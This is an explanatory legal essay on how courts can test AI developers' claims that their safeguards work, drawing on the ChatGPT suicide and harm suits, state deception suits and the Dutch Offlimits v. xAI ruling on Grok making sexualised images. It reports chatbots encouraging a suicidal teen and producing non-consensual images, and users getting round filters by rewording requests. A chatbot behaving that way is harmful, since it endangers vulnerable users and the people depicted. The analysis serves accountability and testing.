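# How courts can test developers' claims that AI safeguards work

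## AI safeguards, expert evidence and the cases now in court

AI developers build safeguards into their products, which are measures meant to stop a system from causing a given harm, such as helping someone make a weapon or encouraging a suicidal user. They also tell users, regulators and judges that these measures work. A statement that a safeguard prevents or reduces a stated harm is an efficacy claim. Since late 2024, lawsuits in the United States have brought a growing number of these claims before courts. Few judges can check such a claim without help, so they rely on expert witnesses. American courts have spent a century working out which experts a jury may hear.

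The best-known of these disputes concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. In August his parents sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's lawyers replied in November that ChatGPT had directed him to “crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times”, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. They also denied that the chatbot caused his death. In a passage that appears in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), they wrote that he had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. The parents' complaint, Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project's *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm, 23 of them with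 more than 90% confidence, and that the company never stopped a conversation.

Both counts could be right, because they measure different things. The model writes a referral to a crisis line in its reply, whereas a flag is a score that separate software gives a message, and the user may never know of it. The parents' lawyers themselves say ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources, which they call perfunctory, and then carried on with the subject. The figure of “more than 100 times” is also not a success rate, because it leaves out how many replies should have contained a referral. OpenAI says the complaint quotes the chats selectively and that it has given the court the transcripts under seal, so for now outsiders cannot count the replies themselves.

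### Where safeguards act

Some safeguards are trained into the model. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing. Its developer then trains it further, on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, until it tends to refuse certain requests and to answer others by suggesting that the user seek help. OpenAI also publishes a rulebook, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project allege that the rules for GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, contradicted each other by requiring the model to refuse requests about self-harm while also requiring it to “assume best intentions” and forbidding it to ask users to clarify their intent. Whatever the rules, trained refusal is only a tendency, so the same request may get a different answer if it is reworded or comes late in a long conversation. In *An update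 on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI wrote that it was testing its models with new methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

Other safeguards are separate programs that monitor traffic between the user and the model. An input filter typically gives each message or image the user sends a score for categories such as self-harm, violence and sexual content. The developer chooses the score that triggers a response, which might be a refusal, a warning, a review by an employee, or just an entry in a log. The Raine allegations concern both detection and response. According to the complaint, the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. If that is true, the filter missed the risk. The software did detect something in the 377 flagged messages, but the parents complain that OpenAI had not tied detection to any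 action. They add that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations, which can reveal patterns that don't show in any single message.

An output filter does the same to the model's draft answer before the user sees it. The parents' lawyers say that ChatGPT's refusals to reproduce copyrighted books and to make images that break its content policy prove that OpenAI can block a response when it wants to. They may be right, but a user cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a filter. Anyone who later has to test one of these safeguards separately will have the same difficulty.

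The remaining safeguards, which act on the account, are age checks, parental controls, warnings to a relative, suspensions and bans. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after the Raine suit, and parents who use them receive safety notifications about their teenagers. These measures depend on knowing who the user is, and Florida's attorney general alleges that children can get past the age limit by entering a false date of birth. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge kept a suspended account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over the account holder's chat logs. An anonymous woman had sued OpenAI, saying that the account holder, her former boyfriend, would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before she sued, when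 it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months.

### How a safeguard's performance becomes a legal question

Most of the private suits treat ChatGPT as a defective product. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove carelessness. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Lawyers for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself, rely on the first test, arguing that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to validate a user's paranoid delusions. The second test calls for more technical evidence, such as how many dangerous conversations a stricter filter would have caught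 and how many harmless ones it would have cut off.

Plaintiffs also plead failure to warn, which depends on the dangers the developer knew about. Internal test results matter to this claim even if nobody disputes them, because they show what the developer knew.

A negligence claim depends on whether the developer took reasonable care. The Raine parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before a Google event. Proof that a safeguard failed does not settle a negligence claim, because a filter can fail despite the developer's care or work despite its carelessness. The woman in the stalking case also sues for negligent entrustment, a less common theory, in her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Plaintiffs ordinarily use that theory against people who lend a car or a gun to someone they should have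 known was dangerous.

A consumer-deception case directly challenges a developer's claim that its safeguards work. Florida's statute covers any representation or omission likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), the Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of falsely telling the public that ChatGPT is safe and that it undergoes adequate safety testing. The state seeks up to $10,000 for each willful violation, meaning one in which the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Because the case concerns OpenAI's statements, it can cover users whom the chatbot never harmed.

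Several plaintiffs also want an injunction, a court order directing the company's future conduct. Damages for Adam Raine's death depend on the safeguards in place in April 2025, but a judge deciding on an injunction needs to know whether the current safeguards work, and the product may have changed several times since the suit began.

Statutes against false safety statements offer another route, though so far a narrow one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make a “materially false or misleading statement” about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. It also bars those with annual revenue above $500 million from making such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general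 can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Catastrophic risk under the law covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through means such as a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. The law could well cover a false claim about ChatGPT's safeguards against giving weapons advice, but not one about how it treats a single suicidal teenager.

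### The suits against OpenAI

Many of the private cases are now being handled together in San Francisco. California courts can group related suits from different counties into a coordinated proceeding, where one judge manages the exchange of evidence and rules on shared questions. The order of 3 February 2026 in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought twelve cases, including the Raine case, into Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, and Adam's father opposed it. The lawyers who requested coordination told the court to expect terabytes of electronic data and numerous expert witnesses. The order also paused the cases until a coordination judge took over.

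The proceeding has kept growing. In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of such suits could rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift expects the litigation to last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant.

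A related case is going ahead in federal court, where Soelberg's estate sued over his suicide. A separate suit over his mother's death belongs to the coordinated proceeding. On 13 April 2026, the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the estate's case or pause it to wait for the state courts. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains his reasoning that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. State and federal courts apply different tests to expert evidence, so his ruling means the same expert on the same chatbot could be allowed to testify in one San Francisco courthouse but not in the other.

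State governments have sued OpenAI mainly over what it told the public. Florida filed first, on 1 June 2026, in Highlands County. According to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*, the suit makes ten claims, including gross negligence, public nuisance and strict liability as well as deception claims. Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed separately in its own courts, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The complaints mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Some also allege that users can easily get around the guardrails, and Iowa adds a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous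 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October in Collin County. The state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and wants to hold Altman personally liable, according to Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety, seeks sweeping reforms*. It also asks the court to make OpenAI bar minors from ChatGPT and get approval for each new model from a court-appointed expert. If a judge granted that last request, the expert would assess safeguards before release, whereas experts usually explain a past injury to a jury. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that the attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate with the backing of Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT. This may bear on why Texas sued, but not on whether the safeguards work.

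The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, is also investigating. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had demanded information from both companies over possible consumer-protection violations and wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Such an inquiry can end without any charge.

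OpenAI's answers vary with the case. It told Texas that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and add safeguards, and that safety rules should apply to the whole industry rather than to one company. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a private suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI's lawyers argue that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment on the mental-health cases, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. Apart from the emergency order about the blocked account, the reported rulings in these cases so far concern where they proceed and who leads them. None of the rulings decides whether a safeguard worked, though a Dutch court has ruled on that question in a case about Grok.

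### What an expert may tell a court

An ordinary witness testifies about what he or she saw, heard or did. An OpenAI engineer, for example, can tell a jury what the logs recorded on a certain night and who set the threshold for a filter. An expert may also give opinions about events he or she did not witness, such as whether a lower threshold would have caught certain messages or whether one week was too short to test a model. Experts can base these opinions on data that other people collected, and even on material the jury would not otherwise see, if specialists in the field reasonably rely on it. Each side usually picks and pays its own experts. Because jurors who cannot follow an expert's reasoning may simply trust the credentials, the judge first decides whether the opinion is reliable enough for them to hear, which lawyers call gatekeeping.

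The oldest test for admitting expert evidence comes from *Frye v. United States*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1923. James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted to call an expert who had given him an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The court rejected the testimony, holding that a scientific method must have gained “general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs”. Under the Frye test, judges rely on the field's opinion of a method instead of evaluating the science themselves, but they may exclude good work because it is new. New York, Illinois and a few other states still use the test.

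Federal courts gave up the Frye test of general acceptance in 1993, when the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two families blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier human studies. The lower courts rejected this evidence because the field did not accept it. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced Frye. Under Daubert, the judge examines the method directly and decides whether it fits the question in the case. The judge considers whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, and whether standards control how people apply it. General acceptance is still one of the considerations.

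Two later Supreme Court decisions clarified how judges should apply *Daubert*. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals in the transformers he had repaired, and his experts relied partly on studies in which researchers had injected infant mice with massive doses. The Court said that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. It also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion, which gives trial judges broad freedom and means that two judges may treat similar experts differently. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a fatal accident after a tire blew out. An engineer had inspected the tire by eye and hand and concluded that it was defective. The Court held that gatekeeping covers technical and experience-based experts as well as scientists,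 and that judges may adapt the *Daubert* questions to the field. *Kumho* is the more important decision for software, because many people who test AI systems for a living are engineers or security specialists rather than laboratory scientists.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert to have relevant knowledge and be able to help the jury. The expert's opinion must rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 clarified that the side offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The committee wrote the amendment because many courts had been admitting doubtful experts and telling the other side to raise its objections to the jury.

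California's leading case on expert evidence is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). Sargon, a dental implant maker with a yearly profit of about $101,000, said the university had mishandled a clinical trial of its product. Its expert estimated the lost profits at between $200 million and more than $1 billion by comparing the firm with the industry's largest companies. The state's supreme court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. Under *Sargon*, a judge excludes opinions that are speculative, that rest on material no expert could reasonably rely on, or that do not follow from the material cited. The judge may not choose between two respectable opinions. California also keeps a version of the *Frye* test for new scientific techniques, so lawyers in Proceeding No. 5431 may argue about both *Sargon* and *Frye*. Judge Seeborg will apply Rule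 702, while Florida and Texas courts follow approaches close to *Daubert*.

All of these tests govern admissibility, meaning whether the jury hears the expert at all. The jury then decides how much weight to give the testimony, and the Supreme Court said in Daubert that cross-examination and opposing evidence are the proper ways to challenge “shaky but admissible evidence”. Suppose an expert for OpenAI runs ten thousand test conversations on the current ChatGPT and finds that it nearly always refers suicidal users to help. One judge might exclude the result because Adam Raine used an older model. Another might admit it and let his parents' lawyers make that point to the jury.

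To decide sufficiency, a judge considers all the evidence a side has put forward and asks whether a reasonable jury could find for that side on each point it has to prove. The gatekeeping ruling often settles this question too. In Daubert and in Joiner, the trial judges rejected the plaintiffs' experts and then ruled for the companies without a trial, because the remaining evidence could not show what caused the injury. But a plaintiff whose expert is admitted can still lose for lack of evidence on another point. Even if the Raine parents proved beyond dispute that OpenAI's filter failed on the night their son died, a judge could end the suit if no evidence would let a jury conclude that a working filter would have saved him.

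## Defining the claim and who must prove it

A developer who tells a court that its safeguards work could mean any of five things:

1. The safeguard exists.
2. It passes the developer's own tests.
3. It works in ordinary use.
4. It would have prevented the harm in this case.
5. It is as good as the law requires.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and proving one rarely proves the next. To show that a filter exists, the developer can produce its settings and an engineer who knows when the company switched it on. Even this may be complicated, because a company may run a filter on its website but not in its phone app, or only for some accounts. To show that the filter passes tests, the developer needs the test questions, the scoring rules and all the results, including the bad ones. But a test covers only the requests its designers thought of.

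Ordinary users write in slang, switch languages and come back to a subject over several weeks. The best evidence of how well a safeguard works under these conditions is a random sample of real conversations, which reviewers label without knowing the filter's decisions. The sample has to include conversations that the filter passed as harmless, because those contain any harm it missed. A company that reviews only flagged messages can learn how many of the flags were false, but not how much harm the filter missed.

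A safeguard's average performance can't establish whether it would have prevented a particular harm. A filter that catches 99% of dangerous conversations may have missed the one at issue. In the Raine case, an expert could run Adam Raine's messages through the version of ChatGPT he used, with a stricter setting, to see whether the software would have ended the conversation, but no software test can show what he would have done next.

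Tests can establish only part of what the law requires. A jury weighing a design's risks against its benefits will also want to know what a better filter would have cost. A legislature can narrow that argument by banning the output itself. Minnesota was the first American state to ban AI-generated fake nudes. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, is challenging the ban, but a federal judge left it in force in September while the case continues, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026).

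Companies seldom say which of the five they mean. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued Elon Musk's SpaceX and affiliated companies over sexualised images that Grok allegedly made of children and of people who had not consented. Oregon accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety features. The company replied that its protections are “designed to refuse any request” for explicit images of minors or real people, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). This is a claim about design, so it could be true even if the protections let a third of such requests through. In March, xAI's lawyers had made a much stronger claim to a court in Amsterdam, which ruled against the company.

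### Offlimits v. xAI

Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that users of his social network, X, could have Grok edit images on the platform. Many users had it undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) lists the measures the companies took in January. The companies say xAI strengthened its safeguards against sexualised images of children on 4 January, partly with input filters that reject certain kinds of request. Around 9 January it limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January X announced that the Grok account on its network could no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Two days later the Guardian reported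 that it had still managed to make short videos of real women stripping to bikinis and post them on X. xAI said it tightened the limits on images of real people again on 20 January, after the Guardian's test, so the test is not evidence against that change.

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that runs a hotline for reporting child abuse images, demanded on 4 February that xAI and two X companies stop Grok from making such pictures. It got no answer and applied for an urgent hearing on 19 February. The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March, categorically rejecting “any suggestion” that Grok permitted users to make intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. They added that the safeguards for minors worked even when users tried to get round them.

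When the two sides met on 9 March, Offlimits said its own tests had still produced both kinds of image, but gave no details. The companies' lawyers wrote the same day to ask which account and tool Offlimits had used, what exactly it had typed, when, and with what results. On 11 March, the day before the hearing, Offlimits sent examples it had made on 9 March after the meeting. It said anyone could still do this easily with a free or paid account.

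The companies argued that the January measures made it impossible to get child abuse material out of Grok, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. Judge E.A. Messer, ruling on 26 March, found the two statements inconsistent. The judge also could not see why the measures covered Grok on X and on grok.com but apparently not the standalone app.

The judge found that the companies had not shown concretely enough that their measures were effective, whereas Offlimits had shown that there was at least justified doubt. Its screenshots came from a video, made on 9 March, that used a photograph of a real man to put him in a sexualised context. The companies did not dispute that Grok had made the video without checking whether he consented. The judge wrote that this happened on the same day as the companies' categorical denial, which cast doubt on how certain they could be.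 By the judgment's own chronology, the denial came three days earlier. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) repeats the error, but it hardly matters because the companies stood by the denial at the hearing.

The evidence about children was weaker. Offlimits submitted pictures of a girl it said was about 14. One was clearly sexualised, but the girl was fictional and the judge could not establish her age. The judge left open whether the picture was illegal and found that some doubt remained about these safeguards too. The companies answered that they had repeated Offlimits's prompts and that Grok had refused them on X. They also said they had not tested prompts that gave a child's age, because the law forbids it. The judge thought this was hard to reconcile with their certainty that no such prompt could succeed.

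The companies' other defence was that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. Their lawyers argued that malicious users keep finding ways round any safeguard and that a fine would punish xAI for what other people do, according to IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non-consensual nudes* (2026). The judge replied that an injunction does not depend on who is liable for the images. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent the images.

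The order forbids xAI to generate or distribute sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands unless those people have expressly consented. It also forbids xAI to produce or distribute child abuse material there. xAI had to explain to Offlimits in writing how it had complied. X may not offer Grok while xAI is in breach, although for X's American company this applies only to breaches of the ban on undressing Dutch residents. Each of the three companies risks a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) maintains that the ban applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. None of the published accounts mentions an appeal, though that does not rule one out.

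### What the test of 9 March proved

If a company says that something is impossible, one example is enough to refute it. The judge therefore needed no statistics, and the ruling is hard to fault on this point. But a single video doesn't show how often the safeguard fails, and the judgment does not record how many times Offlimits tried. One success in three attempts would suggest that the safeguard barely worked, while one in five hundred might mean that it worked fairly well.

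It is also unclear why Grok refused the same prompts when the companies tried them. They may have tested a different product, since they repeated the prompts on X and the judgment does not specify whether Offlimits had used X, the website or the app. This could matter a good deal, because the denial of 6 March did not mention the standalone app. xAI might also have changed the safeguard in the meantime. Or the difference may be due to chance, because image generators and language models can respond differently to identical requests. To find out, an expert would have to repeat the prompts many times on each product, in the version running on 9 March.

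The judge saw a real contradiction, but it concerned child abuse material, while the video showed an adult. For adults, the lawyers had described safeguards that “restrict” users, a more modest claim, although they too had denied outright that Grok permitted such images. They could have told the court that Grok refuses nearly all such requests but that a few get through, and given the numbers. The video would not have refuted that claim, which would also have fitted their argument that no safeguard is perfect. The judge might still have banned the images, since each one is unlawful, but the dispute would have been about how much failure the law tolerates.

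xAI had a fair complaint about verification. Its lawyers asked for the details that an engineer needs to reproduce a failure, and Offlimits sent its examples one day before the hearing. That left little time to trace the cause. On the other hand, xAI had been free to test its own product since January, and the judgment mentions no test results from the company apart from the repeated prompts. An outside group with a few accounts can find failures, but it takes someone with much better access to measure how rare they are.

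Safeguards that protect children are harder to test, because any test that gets past the filter produces an illegal image, so the company had reason to be careful. It could perhaps have tested the input filter with the image generator disconnected, so that a miss would produce only a score. But if a company cannot lawfully test a claim, it should not be certain that the claim is true.

The point about malicious users also has some force. In July 2026 xAI sued a user for the first time, alleging that a South Carolina man had used Grok to make child abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). No developer can test every prompt that a determined person might invent. How far this excuses a failure depends on how much effort the user needed to cause it. If Offlimits was right that the images were easy to make, xAI's defence about determined abusers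 does not explain them.

The judge reasoned that the companies would owe no penalties if they had really made the images impossible, as they claimed. That holds them to their word, but it also turns an overstatement into a requirement of zero failures. An American judge set a similar standard when she ordered the music-sharing service Napster to cut infringement to zero.

An American court should be cautious about borrowing from this case because the procedure was so different. The Dutch *kort geding* is a fast track for urgent disputes, and this one took five weeks from application to judgment. The ruling is provisional and does not bind the judge in a later full trial. The ordinary rules of evidence do not strictly apply, and there is no jury or *Daubert* hearing. A claimant has to make the facts plausible, or *aannemelijk* in the Dutch original, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding*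 (2026). The judge must also accept any assertion the other side does not sufficiently contest, as the companies were told in a notice in Offlimits's *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026). The judgment mentions no expert and lists only lawyers and Offlimits's director for the parties at the hearing. IO+ describes a live demonstration in court, but the judge relied on the screenshots.

American rules would not necessarily have kept the video out. The person who made it could have testified as an ordinary witness about what he or she typed and what Grok produced. Offlimits would have needed an expert only for broader claims, such as an estimate of how often Grok made such videos.

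### A claim that a court can test

Much of the uncertainty in Amsterdam came from details that nobody had specified. Before hearing any expert on a safeguard, a judge could ask the parties to agree on seven of these details, and decide any they can't agree on.

The parties should first define the harm. “Revealing clothing”, “undressed” and “sexualised” describe different sets of pictures, and a filter may do well on one and badly on another. They should also specify the product and the model version, because a company may protect its website better than its app and may replace the model every few months. The dates should match the legal question, which means the day of the injury for damages and the day the company made its statement for a deception claim. Finally, the parties should say which users they mean, since a safeguard may treat a teenager's account, a free account and a business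 customer's account differently.

It is easy to overlook how much effort a user puts into getting past a safeguard, which can range from a careless request to an afternoon of rewording or an attack with specialised software. If a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, nearly two thirds of people who try twenty times will get through at least once. Anyone who quotes a failure rate should therefore say whether it is measured per request, per conversation or per person.

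The last detail is the failure rate that the claim allows. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the safeguard lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. A developer can reduce the miss rate to zero by blocking every request, harmless ones included. No experiment can determine which rates are acceptable. That standard has to come from the law or from what the company promised, and it also depends on scale. If users make a million harmful requests a month, a miss rate of one in a thousand still results in a thousand images.

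Take the statement “Grok's safeguards prevent users from undressing people in photographs.” A version that a court could test might read as follows, with figures invented for the example:

> Between 20 January and 9 March 2026, adults in the Netherlands with free or paid accounts could upload a photograph of a real, clothed adult to Grok on X, on grok.com or in the app, and ask in ordinary language for an undressed image or video. On the model versions then running, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those who did so obtained one, even if they reworded the request up to ten times. Over the same period, Grok refused fewer than 1 in 100 requests for harmless edits, such as a new background.

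Testers could check this with photographs of consenting volunteers. Grok did not prompt users about consent, so the volunteers' consent should not affect its output. xAI might object to the figure of 1 in 1,000, and Offlimits might call it far too generous, but they would then be arguing about the same thing. The testers could calculate statistically how many attempts they need.

### Who has to prove it

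The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. In Amsterdam, Offlimits formally had to make its case plausible, but once it had shown a concrete failure, the companies lost because they could not dispel the doubt. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) also describes the ruling as resting on the companies' failure to demonstrate that the measures worked. Offlimits's director, Robbert Hoving, told reporters that “the burden is on the company” (Cyprus Mail). That goes somewhat further than the judge did, because the companies had to answer only after Offlimits had shown that something was wrong.

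In an American damages suit, the injured person usually has to prove that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. California makes an exception for product design. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a man hurt while operating a loader, the state's supreme court held that a plaintiff need only show that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that manufacturers hold most of the relevant evidence, which is at least as true of AI developers. If the judge in San Francisco applies *Barker* to ChatGPT and the Raine parents show that its design caused their son's death, OpenAI would have to justify its choice of safeguards. The exception does not cover negligence claims.

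American lawsuits over Grok are at an earlier stage. KQED reported that in one, brought by people whose images Grok allegedly altered, the two sides were still arguing over which terms of service the plaintiffs had accepted.

A state that sues for deception has to prove that the company's statement was likely to mislead consumers, but it may not have to prove that the safeguard fails. Under a 1984 Federal Trade Commission policy, a company that makes a factual claim about its product also implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. If the company lacked adequate tests when it made the claim, the claim is deceptive even if it later turns out to be true. Under Florida's statute, courts must give great weight to the Commission's interpretations, so the state's attorney general could make the same argument about ChatGPT. The state would still have to show that the company's tests were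 inadequate, and it would probably need an expert to do so.

Private plaintiffs may not be able to make a developer prove its claims about safeguards. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a group sued a seller of homeopathic remedies and argued that the seller had to prove they worked. The group offered no evidence that they didn't. A California appeals court ruled against the group, holding that only public officials can demand such proof and that private plaintiffs must show the advertising was false. A customer could therefore lose a lawsuit over an untested safeguard claim even if the state could win one.

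The burden is different again when someone asks for an injunction. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. In an American federal court, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) puts the burden on the person seeking an injunction before trial, who must show that they are likely to win the case and to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order. Judges accept less complete evidence at this stage than at trial, which brings the procedure closer to the Dutch one.

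If a developer argues that it has fixed the problem and the court has nothing left to decide, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), which concerned mercury discharges into a river, the Supreme Court said that a company making this argument must show that the conduct “could not reasonably be expected to recur”. xAI would have found that difficult in March, when there was a new video to consider. If the argument fails, the case continues, but to get the injunction the plaintiff must still prove a real danger that the harm will happen again. The best evidence of that danger is usually on the developer's servers.

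## Getting access to the system

An outside expert with an ordinary account can catch a chatbot failing, as Offlimits did with Grok. But the expert depends on the company to find out what score triggers its filter and how many dangerous conversations the filter missed last year, and to test the version that an injured user talked to if the company has since replaced it.

American courts can order a company to provide evidence during discovery, the stage before trial when each side collects evidence from the other. A party can demand documents and data and may get permission to test a product. Federal judges consider whether the material is relevant and whether producing it would cost too much for what is at stake. If the company says the material is a trade secret, the judge will usually want to know exactly why the other side needs it, but someone who has never seen inside the system can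 seldom explain this. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, call this a Catch-22 because the challenger cannot justify access without information that only access would supply.

Judges have often faced this problem in criminal cases involving probabilistic genotyping, software that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a given person.

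### Chubbs and Pickett

In 2012 California prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with murdering a 17-year-old in Long Beach in 1977. A laboratory had matched his DNA to a sample from the victim and estimated that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans would share the profile. Prosecutors then sent the evidence to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company. Its program, TrueAllele, calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer asked for the source code, the program's human-readable instructions. The trial judge ordered the prosecutors to disclose it and excluded the TrueAllele results when they refused.

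In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually known as *Chubbs*, the California Court of Appeal reversed the order to disclose the code. It required a "prima facie, particularized showing" that the code was relevant and necessary to the defence. Chubbs's expert had declared that access to the code was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but he had not explained how he would use it. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, answered that the company disclosed its methods and that published studies had validated the program. The company also offered to run TrueAllele on a limited set of the defence's own data. The court found that Chubbs had not shown why he needed more. It refused to consider a second expert's declaration because the defence had filed it only on appeal.

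California lawyers may not cite *Chubbs* as precedent, because the court did not officially publish the opinion. But the test in *Chubbs* comes from a published civil case about a tyre maker's secret formulas, *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), so it probably applies to the chatbot suits in San Francisco. Under *Bridgestone*, once the challenger shows a specific need, the company must explain its objection to a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. In 2018 a California appeals court also overturned an order to disclose the code and internal validation studies of STRmix, a rival program, according to Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018).

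New Jersey's Appellate Division ruled the other way in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Police had arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and TrueAllele linked him to a revolver and a ski mask. After Perlin testified at a *Frye* hearing, the defence asked for TrueAllele's code before cross-examining him. The appeals court ordered the trial judge to make the state produce the code under a protective order, along with records of the program's design, testing, bugs and changes. It told judges to consider whether such a request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how to protect the company's secrets; and anything unusual about the case.

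This test is not much easier to meet than California's. A year earlier, the same court had thrown out an order to disclose a ballistics program's algorithms because the defence had offered nothing concrete to support its request. Pickett's lawyers, by contrast, had a 24-page declaration from Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had already reviewed the code of two other DNA programs. He listed the materials he needed and explained what he would check.

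Perlin's evidence also looked weaker in New Jersey. Cybergenetics, police crime laboratories or both had carried out all 36 validation studies of TrueAllele. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had co-written six of those and advised on the seventh. Eighteen other courts had refused to allow an independent review of the code. The New Jersey judges called their rulings a "house of cards" because those courts had relied on Perlin's testimony, his studies and one another. None of them had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. An AI developer that offers its own safety report as a reason to refuse access makes much the same argument as Perlin.

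The judges also knew what had happened with the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to disclose its code. Adams and other reviewers found that FST sometimes dropped locations on the DNA from its calculation without alerting the user. Neither the published articles nor the validation materials mentioned this. The New Jersey Appellate Division concluded that FST had overestimated the likelihood of guilt. The medical examiner's office phased it out.

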